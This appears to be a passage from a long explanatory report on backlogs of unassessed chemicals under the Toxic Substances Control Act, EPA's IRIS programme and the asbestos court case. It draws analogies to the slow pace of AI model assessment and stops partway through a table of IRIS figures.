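# Chemical testing backlogs under the Toxic Substances Control Act and the pace of AI model assessment

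## How a backlog of unassessed products arises and what it costs

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main United States law on industrial chemicals, in 1976. Before then, no comprehensive federal statute required a review of new industrial chemicals, and tens of thousands of substances were already on sale when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to administer the Act. The agency has since examined only a small fraction of them in depth. The rest form a backlog of products that nobody has finished assessing.

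Artificial intelligence has a similar problem. Developers release AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) in quick succession, and a careful study of one can take so long that its maker has replaced it before the study ends. Chemical regulators have had a backlog for fifty years and AI evaluators for only a few, so the chemical record is a natural place to look for what goes wrong.

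### The terms of chemical review

The TSCA Inventory is EPA's list of chemicals that companies make in the United States or import. According to EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals*, a chemical on the Inventory is "existing" and any other is "new". An existing chemical may have been in commerce in 1976, or it may have joined the list only last year, after EPA reviewed it.

With some exemptions, anyone who plans to make or import a new chemical commercially must send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days beforehand, according to the agency's guide to the Inventory. EPA calls its new-chemicals programme a "gatekeeper" because it can attach conditions to a substance, or ban its production, before the substance enters commerce. By contrast, a company can keep selling an existing chemical unless EPA acts.

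EPA produces hazard assessments and risk evaluations, which are easy to confuse. A hazard assessment describes what harm a substance can do and at what dose, regardless of who comes into contact with it. A risk evaluation determines whether a chemical, as people actually use it, presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA analyzes that risk by condition of use, meaning a particular way of making, processing, using or disposing of the chemical. A solvent has the same hazard everywhere, but someone who uses it outdoors breathes in far less than someone who uses it in a small, badly ventilated room.

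According to EPA, risk evaluation is the middle stage of the process for existing chemicals, after prioritisation, which selects the chemicals to study, and before risk management. The agency must reach its finding without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a rule EPA proposed in September 2025, restates this duty.

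### Assessing a risk and managing it

The practice of studying risks before regulating them owes much to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. Critics had challenged federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and Congress wanted more reliable science behind such decisions. A committee of scientists, lawyers and policy specialists wrote the report in response.

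The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means characterising the harm that exposure to a hazard may do to people, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. Risk management means comparing possible regulatory responses and choosing one, which involves economics, engineering and politics and requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Assessment has four steps. Hazard identification determines whether the substance can cause the harm, and dose-response assessment determines how the harm grows with the dose. Exposure assessment estimates who is exposed to the substance and in what amounts. Risk characterisation combines these findings into an estimate of how many people will suffer the effect. An EPA hazard assessment covers roughly the first two steps, and a TSCA risk evaluation covers all four.

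The Red Book does not draw a strict line between assessment as science and management as policy. Its committee counted 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment at which the assessor has to choose among several plausible options. Some of these choices can change the result greatly. In one example, scientists used three extrapolation models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Testing more animals would have done little to settle the matter. The largest study at the time used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raises tumour rates by 1 per cent, whereas agencies often worry about risks between one in a thousand and one in 100,000.

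The letter that accompanied the report attributed the basic problem to incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies would not supply. If missing data are delaying the assessments in a backlog, new offices and procedures will shorten the delay only partly.

The 1983 distinction between risk assessment and risk management also fits TSCA imperfectly. A risk evaluation must determine whether a risk is "unreasonable", which is a judgment about acceptable risk, and the committee assigned such judgments to management. Excluding costs from the finding narrows that judgment but does not remove it.

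### How much evidence to demand

An assessor has to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop. Philosophers of science discuss this problem under the name of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

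A little algebra makes the point exact. Suppose that restricting a harmless product costs F, and that leaving a hazardous product unrestricted costs M. If the probability that a product is hazardous is p, restriction costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving the product alone costs p × M. Restriction is therefore the cheaper course whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a hazard is as bad as a needless restriction, restricting a product is justified when the probability that it is hazardous exceeds one half. If missing a hazard is 19 times as bad, that threshold falls to 5 per cent, even though the evidence is the same.

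Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need only report the probability and let others decide. He answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer is rather hasty, since a scientist who reports a wide range commits to much less than one who declares a drug safe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted the argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

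The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, strengthened the argument by examining choices that scientists make long before they report their findings. She drew on research into dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant. In animal tests, a false positive makes a chemical look more dangerous than it is and tends to lead to overregulation, which industry pays for. A false negative tends to lead to underregulation, which harms public health. With a given experiment, researchers can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A larger experiment would reduce both, but a two-year cancer study with just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

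In 1978, Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical reported a study of dioxin in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and their tumour counts differed each time. The seven experts who examined them in 1990 had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. The choice of dose-response model made a larger difference. Countries that assumed a threshold, a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer, set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none, including the United States.

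Regulators rarely see such choices, so they cannot correct for them later. This is Douglas's answer to philosophers such as Ernan McMullin, who held that weighing the consequences of error should be left to the users of science. She still holds that wanting a result to be true is no reason to believe it, and that the consequences of error hardly matter where the chance of error is negligible. In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, she therefore concluded that nobody can claim the assessment stage of the Red Book's scheme is free of values.

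### The default rule

Rudner and Douglas both consider a scientist who has some evidence to weigh. There may be almost no evidence about a product in a backlog, but the law still needs a default rule for it. That rule either allows the product to be sold until somebody demonstrates harm or prohibits its sale until somebody has assessed it.

The same calculation of the harm from errors applies here, except that p is now the share of hazardous products in the whole market. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 products are hazardous and that assessing them all takes a year. If products can be sold before assessment, the public is exposed to 50 hazardous ones for that year. If sale has to wait, buyers go without 950 harmless ones. Waiting is the better rule only if an average hazardous product does more than 19 times as much damage in a year as an average harmless product does good. Nobody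 knows these averages in advance, and a few very bad products can dominate them. Neither rule is neutral, though. Allowing sale before assessment leaves the burden of ignorance on the people exposed, who often don't know they are bearing it. Requiring products to wait shifts that burden to makers and their customers, who do know, and gives makers a reason to produce the missing data quickly.

TSCA applied both defaults at once. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, an archived page on the law before its 2016 reform, describes how substances in commerce in the mid-1970s entered the Inventory without anyone considering whether they were hazardous. This is grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market from a duty that new ones must meet. To control one of these substances later, EPA had to find that it "will present" an unreasonable risk, which the agency took to require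 conclusive data on that chemical. For a new chemical, EPA only had to find that it "may present" such a risk, and could use data on molecules of similar structure.

There is some reason to treat old chemicals differently from new ones. Factories and customers already depend on an old chemical, so a mistaken ban costs more, and this higher F raises the threshold for restricting it. But EPA conceded that the difference meant it might control a new chemical while leaving alone an older one of similar or greater toxicity. The agency also worried that people may take the lack of restrictions on old chemicals as a sign that they are safer. Buyers can't tell from the lack of restrictions whether a chemical was studied with good results or never studied at all.

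### The arithmetic of a backlog

How long the default rule governs depends on throughput, the number of assessments finished per unit of time. Let B0 be the backlog at the start, and count the unassessed products that arrive each year and the assessments that assessors complete each year. After t years the backlog is

B0 + (arrivals − completions) × t

For example, if a regulator had 40,000 unassessed chemicals, received no new ones, and completed 20 assessments every three years, clearing the backlog would take 40,000 ÷ 20 × 3 = 6,000 years. Doubling the staff would cut this to 3,000 years if it doubled the output. Finishing within 40 years would take 1,000 assessments a year, 150 times as many as assumed. If 500 new unassessed chemicals arrived every year, the backlog would grow by about 493 a year at the assumed rate.

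Different policies affect different terms of the formula. Grandfathering sets B0, the starting stock. Requiring review before new products enter the market keeps arrivals near zero, provided the review is a real assessment. Without that requirement, every new product counts as an arrival. The formula ignores products that leave the market. This omission matters for short-lived products, because the backlog can shrink as old versions go out of use, without anyone learning whether they were dangerous.

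No plausible budget would clear a backlog of that size, so the order in which assessors work matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 50 of them hazardous, assessors might have capacity for only 50 assessments. If they choose products at random, they find 2.5 hazardous ones on average, and 47.5 stay in use undetected. If they rank the products perfectly, they find all 50, twenty times as many for the same effort.

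Perfect ordering would require the knowledge that the assessments are meant to provide, but partial ordering is still useful. A rough screen that cut the list from 1,000 to 200 without losing a hazardous product would raise the expected number of hazardous products found in 50 random assessments from 2.5 to 12.5. The 1983 committee described this as a "worst-first" approach, suited to programmes with a finite and known set of chemicals, and gave EPA's lists of suspect pesticide ingredients as an example. It thought short-term laboratory tests and comparisons of molecular structure useful for such sorting, though rarely sufficient to show that a substance was hazardous. The number of hazards found depends heavily on how agencies set priorities, but the committee noted that they did this less systematically and less visibly than they prepared their regulations. Hazardous products that a screen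 misses go to the back of the queue and may never be assessed, which is part of the wider trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Counting finished assessments also assumes that a finished assessment is still worth something. It may have gone stale. Staleness is the condition of an assessment whose subject has been replaced or changed by the time the work is done. If the assessment starts on the day of release and takes time T, and the product stays in use unchanged for time L, the share of the product's life that the finished assessment covers is

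max(0, 1 − T/L)

If assessment starts when a product is released, a three-week study of a product that lasts 26 weeks provides results for the remaining 88 per cent of its life, while an eight-month study of a product that lasts six months finishes after the product is gone. Industrial chemicals tend to do well by this measure even when assessment is slow, because they stay in commerce for so long. A five-year study of a substance that stays in commerce for forty years still provides results for nearly 88 per cent of that time.

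A rule requiring assessment before release would raise the covered share to 100 per cent, but the ratio T/L would still matter. Without the rule, T/L is the share of a product's life during which the public uses it unassessed. With the rule, it is roughly the share of the product's commercial life that the maker loses. The loss is smaller if the successor must also wait, because the older product then stays current for longer.

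The formula can undervalue stale assessments, because findings about one version may carry over to the next. How much carries over is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between chemicals and AI models.

### Published comparisons of AI with toxic substances

Several people have compared AI with toxic substances in print, though mostly not to discuss queues. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, likened machine learning to asbestos in a remark on health care that the Berkman Klein Center published (2019). He said that it turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and that any latent bad effects may come to light when it is already too hard to remove. He repeated the comparison in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), where he also called himself an optimist. His example there was an airline's online agent, where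 the customer can't tell what mixture of person and model is answering. Zittrain's point is about the difficulty of correcting a mistake late, which the staleness formula leaves out. A model may be out of date within months while products that other firms have built on it stay in use.

In a blog post titled *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) used REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, as a model for regulating AI. Its principle of "no data, no market" keeps a substance off the market by default until its maker has supplied safety information. In an explicit thought experiment, Dodds imagined that companies might have to register certain AI applications, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs with competitors, much as chemical firms share animal tests.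 Dodds noted that shared data and models might lose their usefulness over time, and that few applications may have similar enough data requirements to make sharing worthwhile.

PFAS, the persistent synthetic compounds that the press calls forever chemicals, have drawn attention more recently. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades, discusses why people are bad at foreseeing slow and invisible harms from new technology.

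The fullest treatment is Miranda Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). She recounts that around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont saw that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Bogen expects some AI harms to build up just as gradually, for instance when a hiring system ranks certain candidates a little lower every time. AI developers hold most of the evidence about such harms, as DuPont did about PFAS.

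Her main lesson, though, is that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". She means assumptions inside an assessment, such as the shape of a dose-response curve, not the default rule on whether a product can be sold. Her example is a May 2025 executive order that told the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. She says the order was not a response to new epidemiological data.

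Bogen also says the analogy is limited, because the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas AI models keep multiplying and minor changes can alter how safe they are. In the backlog formula, the problem with chemicals is the huge starting stock, while the problem with models is the rate of new arrivals. Assessing the worst first suits a fixed list, but the list of models keeps changing, so the order has to be revised. Small changes also shorten L, since a model needs a new assessment whenever its developer alters it in a way that matters, even if its name stays the same.

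Her remaining concession is that many AI systems produce text and images, so restricting them raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not. This affects the choice of default, because it adds to the harm of holding back a harmless model. A regulator should therefore want more evidence of danger before holding a model back.

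## The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act and the chemicals already on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. EPA could review any of these grandfathered chemicals later, but it had no general duty to do so, no deadline and no prescribed method. By 2005 it had internally reviewed an estimated 2 per cent of them, or roughly 1,200.

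### Counting the chemicals

By 2005 the Inventory listed more than 82,000 chemicals, about 20,000 of them added to the original stock after EPA's premanufacture review. Growth has since slowed. The total was 86,607 in August 2021, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2021), and 86,862 in July 2025, according to EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*.

Only 42,578 of the 86,862 chemicals on the list (49 per cent) are active, meaning that EPA currently knows them to be in use in US commerce. The older totals of 62,000 and 82,000 do not separate active from inactive chemicals, so comparing 62,000 with 42,578 would wrongly suggest progress. Inactive chemicals may also return to use. Between 2021 and 2025 the active count rose by 625 while the whole list grew by only 255, so some of the newly active chemicals had probably been on the list for years.

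### Findings before tests

In 1976 Congress declared that the companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data on them. But under the Act, a company had to test an existing chemical only if EPA issued a rule under section 4 ordering it to.

To issue such a rule, EPA first had to find either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, or that companies made or would make it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts might reach people or the environment. In either case, EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient to predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to supply the missing data. It then had to propose the rule, consider public comments and issue a final version before companies had to start testing.

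In *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007), Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense (also known as the Environmental Defense Fund), called this a "classic Catch 22", because EPA typically had to make its findings with little data about the chemical. The exposure finding required no evidence of toxicity, but EPA officials told GAO that exposure was particularly hard to document. EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, and how much they received over what period. Measuring this for thousands of chemicals was not feasible, so the agency relied mostly on estimates.

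Officials said that finishing a section 4 rule took between two and ten years. In 1994 they estimated that issuing one cost about $68,500 to $234,000. By 2005 EPA had required tests for 185 chemicals, or about seven a year since 1979.

The reporting rules made the shortage of data worse. A company that learned of a substantial risk from its chemical had to notify EPA immediately, but it generally had no duty to submit test results showing low toxicity. Because a company that ran no tests had nothing to report, firms had a reason not to test. EPA also did not receive the reassuring results that would have let it set chemicals aside.

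Industry representatives told GAO that EPA already had the authority it needed. Under section 8, it could order companies to hand over their studies and exposure data, then use these to justify a testing rule. EPA replied that writing one rule after another would be slow and costly. Industry's approach would have revealed unpublished studies but would not have produced new data.

### The Interagency Testing Committee and its results

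Congress expected other agencies to help EPA choose chemicals for testing. Section 4(e) created the Interagency Testing Committee, an independent advisory body that now has 14 federal member organisations, according to EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee*. The committee meets every six months and puts chemicals that need study on a Priority Testing List. When the committee designated a chemical for testing, EPA had to start writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

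From 1979 EPA tried to speed up testing by negotiating voluntary agreements with companies. In 1984 a federal court in New York held that the agency could not use these in place of rules for chemicals the committee had designated. EPA responded in 1986 with agreements it considered legally enforceable. Testing under these usually began within a year, and EPA did not need to make the risk or exposure finding, but companies had to agree to them. By 2005 the agreements covered about 60 chemicals. EPA had formally decided not to require tests for another 250, sometimes because someone had supplied the data while it was preparing a rule or an agreement.

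This system produced few results in its early years. GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990) reports that by the end of fiscal year 1989, the committee and EPA had identified less than 1 per cent of the chemicals for testing, and EPA had complete test data on six. GAO partly blamed poor attendance by committee members, which deprived the committee of information it needed to make recommendations. GAO (1991) found that EPA had by then received results on 22 chemicals and assessed 13. EPA had concluded that three were dangerous, but had neither regulated them nor warned the public.

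Section 4 was only partly responsible for this. The existing-chemicals programme had $23 million in fiscal year 1984, a third less than in 1981, and GAO (1984) described it as a low priority compared with EPA's other duties under the Act. EPA could have spent more on writing test rules if it had wanted more of them, but at the top of GAO's cost range, the whole $23 million would have paid for only about 100 rules a year.

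EPA restricted even fewer existing chemicals. By 2005, it had regulated five chemicals or groups of chemicals under section 6, which gave it the power to ban or limit them. By contrast, its reviews of 32,000 new chemicals had led to some action to reduce risk on more than 3,500. That total includes about 1,600 cases in which companies withdrew their own notices, sometimes because they doubted that sales would repay the cost of testing. Even without the withdrawals, EPA acted on about 6 per cent of new chemicals and less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of old ones, and differences in safety are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

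### What anyone knew about the chemicals

In 1984, the National Research Council published *Toxicity Testing*. Its committees began with 65,725 entries from lists of pesticides, drugs, cosmetics, food additives and TSCA chemicals. According to the study's *Summary and Conclusions*, they drew a stratified random sample of 675, then randomly picked 100 from those with at least minimal toxicity information. Forty of the 100 were TSCA chemicals. For each substance, the reviewers listed the tests needed given its use and likely exposure, compared the available studies with reference protocols, and judged whether the evidence would support an assessment of its health hazards.

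The committees could have made a complete assessment for about 18 per cent of drugs, 10 per cent of pesticides, 5 per cent of food additives and 2 per cent of cosmetic ingredients, but for none of the 40 TSCA chemicals. They thought the differences largely reflected how people used the substances and what the law had required, since drugs and pesticides had the longest history of compulsory testing.

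None of the 40 chemicals had complete data, but the sample was small. If a share q of such chemicals had complete data, the chance that 40 random picks would miss all of them is (1 − q)^40, which falls below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 7 per cent. The true share was therefore probably below 7 per cent, and it was probably lower across the whole Inventory, because the reviewers had already left out the chemicals with the least information.

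The committees did not estimate how many of the substances were harmful, and they had no access to companies' proprietary data. They also assessed the quality of existing tests. About 80 per cent of the short-term toxicity tests did not need repeating, compared with only 33 to 50 per cent of the long-term ones. The committees found no data on the extent of exposure for 36 of the 100 substances.

For *Toxic Ignorance* (1997), the Environmental Defense Fund sampled the chemicals in heaviest commercial use and searched the public record for the results of basic toxicity tests. It could not find results for nearly 75 per cent of the sampled chemicals. The group later gave the figure as 71 per cent in a press release, *EDF Applauds Clinton Administration Initiative On Chemical Testing*, which noted that a lack of tests did not mean the chemicals were harmful.

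In 1998, according to GAO, EPA checked the publicly available data on all 2,863 chemicals that companies had made or imported in amounts above one million pounds in 1990. It looked for six basic kinds of information that governments had agreed were necessary for a first screening of a chemical's toxicity and what happens to it in the environment. About 7 per cent of the chemicals (roughly 200) had all six, 50 per cent had between one and five, and 43 per cent (roughly 1,230) had none.

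These studies used different standards, so their percentages do not form a trend. A complete hazard assessment requires far more data than a screening set. The Environmental Defense Fund looked for toxicity tests, whereas EPA also looked for data on environmental fate, which may explain why fewer chemicals passed EPA's check. All of the studies counted a chemical as untested if its maker had kept the test results private. Each study showed that, two decades after the Act, the public could not tell which of the most heavily used chemicals were safe.

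### The High Production Volume Challenge

After *Toxic Ignorance*, EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry's trade association agreed on a voluntary alternative to section 4. In the High Production Volume Challenge, launched in 1998, companies "sponsored" chemicals made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. A sponsor summarised the existing studies, published a plan for filling the gaps, and then submitted a final set of screening data, which was due by the end of 2004.

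Industry expected to spend $500 million to $700 million testing 2,800 chemicals, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*. That is about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, not much more than EPA could spend writing a single test rule.

Denison reported that by July 2007 sponsors had submitted final data sets for about 40 per cent of the 2,782 chemicals on the list. Another 20 per cent had only a test plan or a pending international review, and 15 per cent had neither. EPA had exempted or removed 15 per cent, often because production had apparently fallen. The remaining 10 per cent were "orphans" that no company had agreed to sponsor. EPA had said it would order tests on orphans but had done so for only 16 of 265.

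Denison gave industry a D and EPA a C-minus for their work on a programme that his own employer had helped to design. He also acknowledged that no earlier effort had produced public data on so many chemicals so quickly. The programme produced roughly 1,100 final data sets in nine years, or about 120 a year, some seventeen times the pace under section 4.

Some of the data were not as good as new test results, though. Sponsors put more than 80 per cent of their chemicals into groups, so that results for one could stand in for the others, and they proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the data points. Denison thought that they relied too heavily on such methods. But there was a good reason to use them, since they could avoid a great deal of animal testing. In *Animal Use and Lessons Learned*, Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012) raised concerns about animal testing under the programme.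 When Denison wrote, EPA had only begun to check whether the final sets were complete. Nearly 600 further chemicals had reached high volume since the launch, and sponsors had come forward for only 40 per cent of them.

### How much the raw count overstates the problem

The figure of 62,000 unreviewed chemicals probably overstates the danger. According to Denison, a critic of the industry's position, about 300 chemicals, each made in amounts above a billion pounds a year, account for more than 99 per cent of industrial chemical tonnage. Many of the others reach few people. The National Research Council's committees noticed that substances people swallow or put on their skin had generally been tested more than those people are not expected to touch, which is a sensible way to spend a testing budget. Many of the chemicals that the authorities had singled out for testing also turned out not to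 need regulation. In late 1991 GAO listed 16 chemicals whose test results EPA had reviewed, and EPA had decided to take no further action on eight of them.

At the section 4 pace of seven chemicals a year, testing all 62,000 would have taken about 8,700 years. Testing only the 2,863 high-volume chemicals would still have taken about 400 years, and testing only the 1,230 for which EPA found no data would have taken about 170. The low-exposure argument also doesn't apply to those 1,230, since they are among the chemicals made in the largest amounts.

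Production volume is also an imperfect guide to danger. People may be more exposed to a minor chemical used in a household spray than to one made in huge volumes that never leaves a sealed plant. EPA believed that some lower-volume chemicals might also deserve testing. A company that had described its expected production in a premanufacture notice usually did not have to file again if its output later grew.

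Most chemicals on the Inventory are quite plausibly harmless in practice, but the people who said so could not identify which ones. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that neither the Interagency Testing Committee nor EPA had produced a list of chemicals that did not require testing. Their argument would be much stronger with such a list.

### The asbestos ban

Scientists, by contrast, had studied asbestos for decades and knew that its fibres caused lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs). It should have been the easiest existing chemical for EPA to ban under section 6.

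EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at every level of exposure. It proposed restrictions in 1986, took more comments and issued its final rule in 1989. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, with deadlines in 1990, 1993 and 1996. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

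Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that EPA could use TSCA to deal with it across many industries, but he rejected the case for a ban.

His main objection concerned a phrase in section 6, which required EPA to protect against a risk "using the least burdensome requirements". The section listed possible measures, from a total ban to limits on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping. The court held that before imposing a ban, EPA had to consider each option, starting with the least burdensome, work out its costs and benefits, and show that it would not reduce the risk enough. EPA had compared only the outcomes of no further regulation and no asbestos at all. It had not calculated the effect of any measure in between because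 it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk, but the judge replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

A hypothetical example shows why the middle options matter. Suppose a ban would prevent 100 deaths at a cost of $500 million, and better workplace controls would prevent 90 at a cost of $50 million. The ban would cost $5 million per death prevented compared with doing nothing, but $45 million per additional death prevented compared with the controls, because it would prevent only ten more deaths for an extra $450 million. The manufacturers had argued that stricter controls could cut workplace exposure from brakes and similar products by as much as 90 per cent, but EPA had refused to include improved workplace controls in its comparison.

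The court also objected that the overall figures hid large differences between products. EPA's own estimates for five of them were as follows.

| Product | Deaths prevented over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
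| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Together these products accounted for about nine-tenths of the rule's estimated cost but only about 39 of the deaths it would have prevented. Most of the benefit came from brakes and other friction products, at a much lower cost per death prevented. The court said it might have upheld a ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles if EPA had properly considered the milder options, because most new vehicles already had non-asbestos brakes.

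EPA argued that the most expensive bans would save more lives after 2000, when its calculations stopped. The judge answered that the agency could not stop counting after 13 years and then treat the uncounted benefits as decisive. This criticism is fair, but the cutoff also means that the table understates what the bans would have achieved. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and a 20-year-old worker would have stayed at risk long after the count ended.

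Another difficulty was that EPA had declined to weigh the harm from the materials that would replace asbestos. It argued that regulating a known and serious danger should not have to wait until someone had quantified the risks of every replacement. But a study EPA commissioned had raised doubts about whether replacement brakes would be safe on older cars. EPA also acknowledged that producing ductile iron or PVC pipe, the likely alternatives to asbestos cement pipe, might carry cancer risks similar to those of producing asbestos pipe. The court required EPA to compare risks whenever an interested party produced credible evidence that the likely replacements were harmful, though the agency did not have to seek out and test every substitute.

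The judge also faulted EPA for changing its method after the public hearings had closed, when it began to estimate exposure for some products from similar activities elsewhere. The change raised the estimated number of deaths prevented from 120 to 168 and accounted for almost 80 per cent of the benefits for gaskets. Manufacturers had no chance to challenge it. TSCA required a rule to have "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole, a stricter test than courts apply to most federal rules. The court held that evidence nobody had been able to contest did not meet this test.

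The court sent the rule back to EPA to reconsider. It let the agency ban future uses of asbestos, as well as asbestos products that had already left the US market when EPA issued the rule in July 1989. Companies could keep selling most asbestos products still on the market.

Any later ban required much more work. Section 6 listed seven kinds of requirement, so banning six products might mean analysing up to 42 combinations of product and requirement, and a manufacturer could challenge each of them in court. Objections to substitutes added to the work because the substitutes were often existing chemicals that nobody had assessed either, so EPA could have to study one part of the backlog before it could act on another. EPA officials told GAO that the costs of regulating a chemical were usually easier to document than its risks, and that it was difficult to prove that a measure was the least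 burdensome one.

The court accepted EPA's judgment on most of the science behind the asbestos rule, including its decision to treat all types of asbestos fibre alike, so more toxicology would not have saved the rule. In the Red Book's terms, EPA lost on risk management, a stage it had not reached for most chemicals in the backlog. The testing programme had stalled well before 1991, so the ruling cannot explain the backlog. It did make clearing the backlog less useful, because a finished assessment was now much less likely to lead to a restriction. GAO counted one rule on an existing chemical after the asbestos rule, for hexavalent chromium, but EPA issued it in 1990, before the ruling. Rothschild (2024) recounts that lawyers long considered the Act a dead letter after the asbestos case, and that EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Congress did not remove the "least burdensome"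 requirement until 2016.

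## IRIS, EPA's hazard assessment programme, 1985 to 2026

Besides regulating chemicals under TSCA, EPA used other laws to limit air pollution, set drinking water standards and decide how thoroughly polluters had to clean up waste sites. For all of these it needed to know how toxic each chemical was, and in 1985 it created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) so that its offices would evaluate toxicity consistently. The name covers both a database and the programme that filled it. By September 2020 the database held 571 finished assessments. In April 2026 EPA told its offices to assess toxicity themselves.

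### What an assessment contained

An IRIS assessment covered the first two of the Red Book's four steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment. In the first, EPA's scientists described the illnesses that long-term exposure to a chemical might cause. For cancer they also chose one of five labels, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". In the second, they gave numbers if the available studies supported any.

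For illnesses other than cancer, the main number was the reference dose, the amount of a chemical that a person can probably swallow every day for life without appreciable risk. Assessors typically start from a dose that does no apparent harm to laboratory animals and divide it by uncertainty factors. Suppose rats tolerate 10 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, gives a reference dose of 0.1 milligrams a day per kilogram, or 7 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. The reference concentration is the equivalent for a chemical in the air that people breathe. According to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2013), both numbers are uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

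For cancer, EPA estimated potency, meaning how much each unit of exposure adds to a person's lifetime risk. If a gas adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic metre of air, people who breathe air containing half a microgram per cubic metre all their lives face an added risk of about 5 in a million. EPA published the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range, so the true risk could well be lower. Industry later objected strongly to this choice.

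Regulators combined these numbers with estimates of exposure to decide what was safe in a particular place. The numbers were the default starting point at sites under Superfund, the federal clean-up programme for hazardous waste, and they informed drinking-water goals and reviews of toxic air pollution, according to Targ, Leopold and colleagues in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. State agencies and foreign regulators used them too. Users visited the database about 9 million times a year, according to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008). No other federal agency estimated both cancer potency and the risk of other illnesses, so when IRIS was delayed, regulators often had no other federal source for these estimates.

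### From literature search to publication

In 2008 a draft IRIS assessment went through seven rounds of review or approval. The process began when EPA asked its offices, other agencies and the public to nominate chemicals. The programme chose some and called for relevant studies. Staff then reviewed the literature and wrote a draft under a scientist called the chemical manager. Three or four EPA colleagues checked the draft, then a committee of 18 senior EPA health scientists reviewed it. Next it went to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which gathered comments from other agencies such as the Department of Defense. Outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the public could comment. After revising it, the chemical manager took it back to the EPA committee and to OMB, and finally to senior managers for approval.

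EPA reorganised this procedure into seven steps in May 2009. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2011) gives the new target as 23 months for most assessments, compared with an estimated six to eight years under the old procedure. The 23 months included 345 days for drafting but excluded the literature search.

### Completed assessments

GAO's figures for the years before this reform show money and staff rising while output fell.

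| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Funding | Drafts sent to OMB | Assessments completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
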